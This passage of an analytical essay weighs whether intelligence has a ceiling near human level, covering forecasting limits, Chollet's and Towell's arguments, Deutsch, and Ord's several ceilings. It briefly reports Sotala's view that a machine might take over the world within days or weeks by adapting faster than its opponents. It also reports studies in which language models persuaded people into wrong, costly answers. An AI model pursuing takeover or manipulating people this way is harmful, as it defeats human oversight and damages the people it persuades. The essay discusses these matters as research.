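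After a year the best volunteers, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the rest scored 0.37, equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 65 percent and 57 percent respectively. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent, although the questions had changed and some may have been easier. They also predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. So most volunteers had been well short of the limit, and better reasoning was enough to triple how far ahead people could predict.

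A field can also become more predictable. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists learned which measurements mattered. Sotala suggests that a more capable mind might find such measurements in fields that people consider impossible to predict. Even when such a mind can't foresee an event, it may predict the consequences. Tetlock had no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of September 11, 2001, but he thought they could have answered questions about how the United States and the Taliban would respond.

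### Errors that double every two days

Some uncertainty would remain for any mind. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, tiny differences grow until they change everything. Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast is useless once it is off by 5 degrees:

useful days = 2 × log₂(5 / initial error)

If the initial measurements are off by 0.1 degrees, the forecast is useful for about 11 days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster with the same thermometers can't work out the missing digits, because the data don't contain them. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest.

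Pure chance sets an even stricter limit on prediction. If half the atoms of a radioactive substance decay within an hour, then as far as physicists know, the best possible forecast for any one atom is a 50 percent chance that it will decay in that hour.

But a small advantage can matter a lot over many uncertain outcomes. Someone who wins 55 percent of even-money bets will often lose the next one, yet has about a 99.9 percent chance of being ahead after a thousand. Strong players also don't need to foresee a whole game, because they can respond to each move as it comes. Sotala therefore thought that a machine could not plan a whole world takeover in advance, but might adapt faster than its opponents. He couldn't rule out a takeover within days or weeks. He based this on finding no clear obstacle, which is much weaker than evidence that it would happen.

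### Chollet's ball

Chollet made a different argument for a limit, in a post that Towell quotes and answers in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning how efficiently a learner turns experience into models that work in new situations. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, little improvement is left. Machines will have more speed and memory, but Chollet considers these "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

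Towell takes Chollet to mean that people are already close to the maximum possible efficiency. In 2019, Chollet had seen no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as the maximum. The two views are compatible if human efficiency is slightly below the maximum.

Chollet is right that a bound exists, because no learner can get more information from its experience than the experience contains, but that doesn't show how close people are to it. Children learn grammar from far fewer words than language models do, but the best possible learner might need even fewer. Chess suggests that people are well short of the bound, because a master needs 10,000 hours or more to learn patterns that take only about 70 hours to look through. Much of the extra time probably goes into relearning what the player forgot, which an ideal learner wouldn't have to do.

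It would also be a strange coincidence if the best possible learner were about as good as a brain whose size depends on food and the width of the birth canal. Sotala made this point in 2016, and Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it anthropocentric to count on a plateau near the human level. The coincidence argument makes a limit exactly at our level unlikely, but it doesn't show how far above us the limit is.

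An improvement that looks small on one scale can still matter a great deal. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares two ways of measuring the same system, by the share of tasks it gets right, which can never exceed 100 percent, and by how long it goes between failures, which has no upper limit. If a project has 1,000 steps and every one has to succeed, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the project about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that is right 99.99 percent of the time will complete it nine times in ten.

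In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the journalist Mukunda (2026) applies diminishing returns to knowledge, arguing that the more anyone knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. This argument matches Jones's evidence on inventors and scientists, but it applies less to machines because they can copy knowledge.

### What a notebook can't do

Towell's most effective objection is to Chollet's remark about external tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only around seven at a time, and would miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another at once. Biologists with supercomputers worked on it for decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict proteins' shapes.

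A simpler puzzle shows what is right and wrong with this reply. Suppose a lamp has 500 switches, which someone keeps setting at random, and it lights when an odd number of ten particular switches are on. Knowing the positions of any nine of those ten doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, so a person who looks for patterns a few switches at a time will never find one. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible groups of ten, far too many to try.

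But a standard method from algebra finds the right ten from slightly more than 500 observations. It takes roughly 40 million simple steps, and each requires holding only a few numbers in mind. A person who knew the method could do this with the notebook, though at one step per second it would take a year and four months without sleep.

AlphaFold is another example. People designed it, and it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so Chollet would call it a tool that people can use. But it also found patterns that nobody had found unaided, and a machine with the same ability built in could use that ability as easily as people use their eyes.

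Towell also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that a learner can be close to optimal only for some kinds of problem. This argument has the same weakness as Chollet's own use of the theorem in 2017. Towell's last objection is more about safety than ability. If people can build systems whose reasoning they can't follow, they may be unable to control those systems, however efficiently people learn.

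### Whether people can understand anything, given time

The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger claim about people in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls them universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument is that any ordinary computer can run any other computer's programs if it has enough time and memory, and a person with enough paper can follow the same instructions by hand. On this view, a superintelligence could be faster than people, but people could in principle understand any explanation it had.

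Chimpanzees can't follow written instructions at any speed, so something important did change between them and us. But a person can carry out a program without understanding it. Someone could execute every step of a chess program by hand, for example, without learning why its moves are good.

Human intuition is not universal. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives the example of drawing a route through a set of points, where people are good at finding a short route by eye but bad at finding a long one. They can write a program to find the long one, so this weakness doesn't refute Deutsch, but it shows how much his claim depends on tools.

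Lifespan is a harder limit, since no one can finish learning a subject that takes longer than a lifetime to learn. Written versions of the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages. At an hour per page and 2,000 hours a year, reading one would take more than 125 years. A team could divide the pages, but then no member would understand the whole proof. Mathematicians may well find a much shorter version, as researchers did within days for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But if a true result has no short explanation, people could check every step of its proof and still never understand why it holds.

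The forum user davidmanheim writes in *davidmanheim's shortform* that superhuman chess is still chess, and a good player can mostly follow AlphaZero's games. In other fields, he writes, greater ability might lead to reasoning that people can't follow at all. He isn't sure whether AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol is an example of such reasoning or just a style that people have since learned. So far, mathematics looks more like chess, since experts who read the new proofs often recognize the ideas in them.

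### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the room above people varies by field. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that chess is a misleading example because it involves so little chance. They argued that in some other fields, most of the remaining error is unavoidable and people are already close to the minimum. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

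The Brier score shows how this could happen. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.42 on average, while someone who says 60 percent scores 0.44. The perfect forecaster's advantage is only 0.02 points, and it would take a great many questions to detect.

It is hard to know when the remaining error is unavoidable. Someone watching a coin toss from across the room can't predict the result, but measuring the spin with a high-speed camera makes it much more predictable. Similarly, a machine that read every local newspaper in every language might be able to predict some events that seem random.

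In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of language models. They scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, on a scale where lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Even a tie wouldn't settle the question, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim implies that models will match the best human teams and then stop improving. It would take years of further results to test that.

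The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to those who see little room above the human level. In a 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took an online quiz for money while a persuader tried to talk them into particular answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for correct answers or for wrong ones, which cost the quiz-takers money. In another 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 was given facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive side in about 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive.

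These models were already better than ordinary people at persuading others, and current models are much more capable. But the human persuaders weren't professional negotiators or fraudsters, and the people being persuaded stood to lose a quiz bonus, which matters far less than their savings, so the prediction about trained people could still hold. Even if it does, a machine only as persuasive as a skilled person could talk to millions of people at once, which no person can do.

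In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expect the pace of change in people and organizations to matter more than AI's abilities. This position depends less on there being a ceiling on those abilities. For example, a hospital that takes five years to adopt a better diagnostic system will be slow to benefit from it, whether the system is slightly or vastly better than a doctor.

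### Several ceilings at different heights

Many of these disagreements are about different limits. Ord distinguishes several limits that an AI might reach as it improves its own successors, and the table lists four of them.

| Limit | What sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Facts and outcomes that no reasoning can supply | A genius with only a king can't beat a competent player with a king and queen |
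| Intelligence per unit of resource | Available matter and energy | The Solar System has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars |
| Type of hardware | The best device of one kind | A perfect silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best program of one kind | A perfect neural network may waste much of its computing power |

Ord adds that training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words, and that an AI's improvement may stall earlier because of a flaw in the system it started from.

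The arguments by Lawrence and by Narayanan and Kapoor concern the limits of intelligence itself. Chollet's ball analogy concerns how well the best possible algorithm could use experience. *Limits to Learning* is about the limits of data. Evidence for one limit doesn't show how high the others are, and the lowest limit at a given time is the one that constrains progress.

People have already reached the ceiling in a few tasks, such as tic-tac-toe. A careful child draws every game, and no machine can do better against that child. Computer hardware still seems very far from its ceiling. On 20 watts, the power the brain uses, a current chip would perform about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, while the physical limit set by Landauer's principle is about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. One operation can involve erasing many bits, but even at a thousand erasures per operation, the gap is more than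 a hundred thousandfold.

Recent progress can't reveal where the lowest ceiling is. Ord uses a standard formula for growth that eventually levels off:

growth per year = kA × (1 − A/K)

Here A is the current level of ability, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when ability is far below the ceiling. Suppose one AI's ceiling is 100 times its present level and another's is a million times. If k is the same for both, the first now grows only 1 percent more slowly than the second. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to show that difference.
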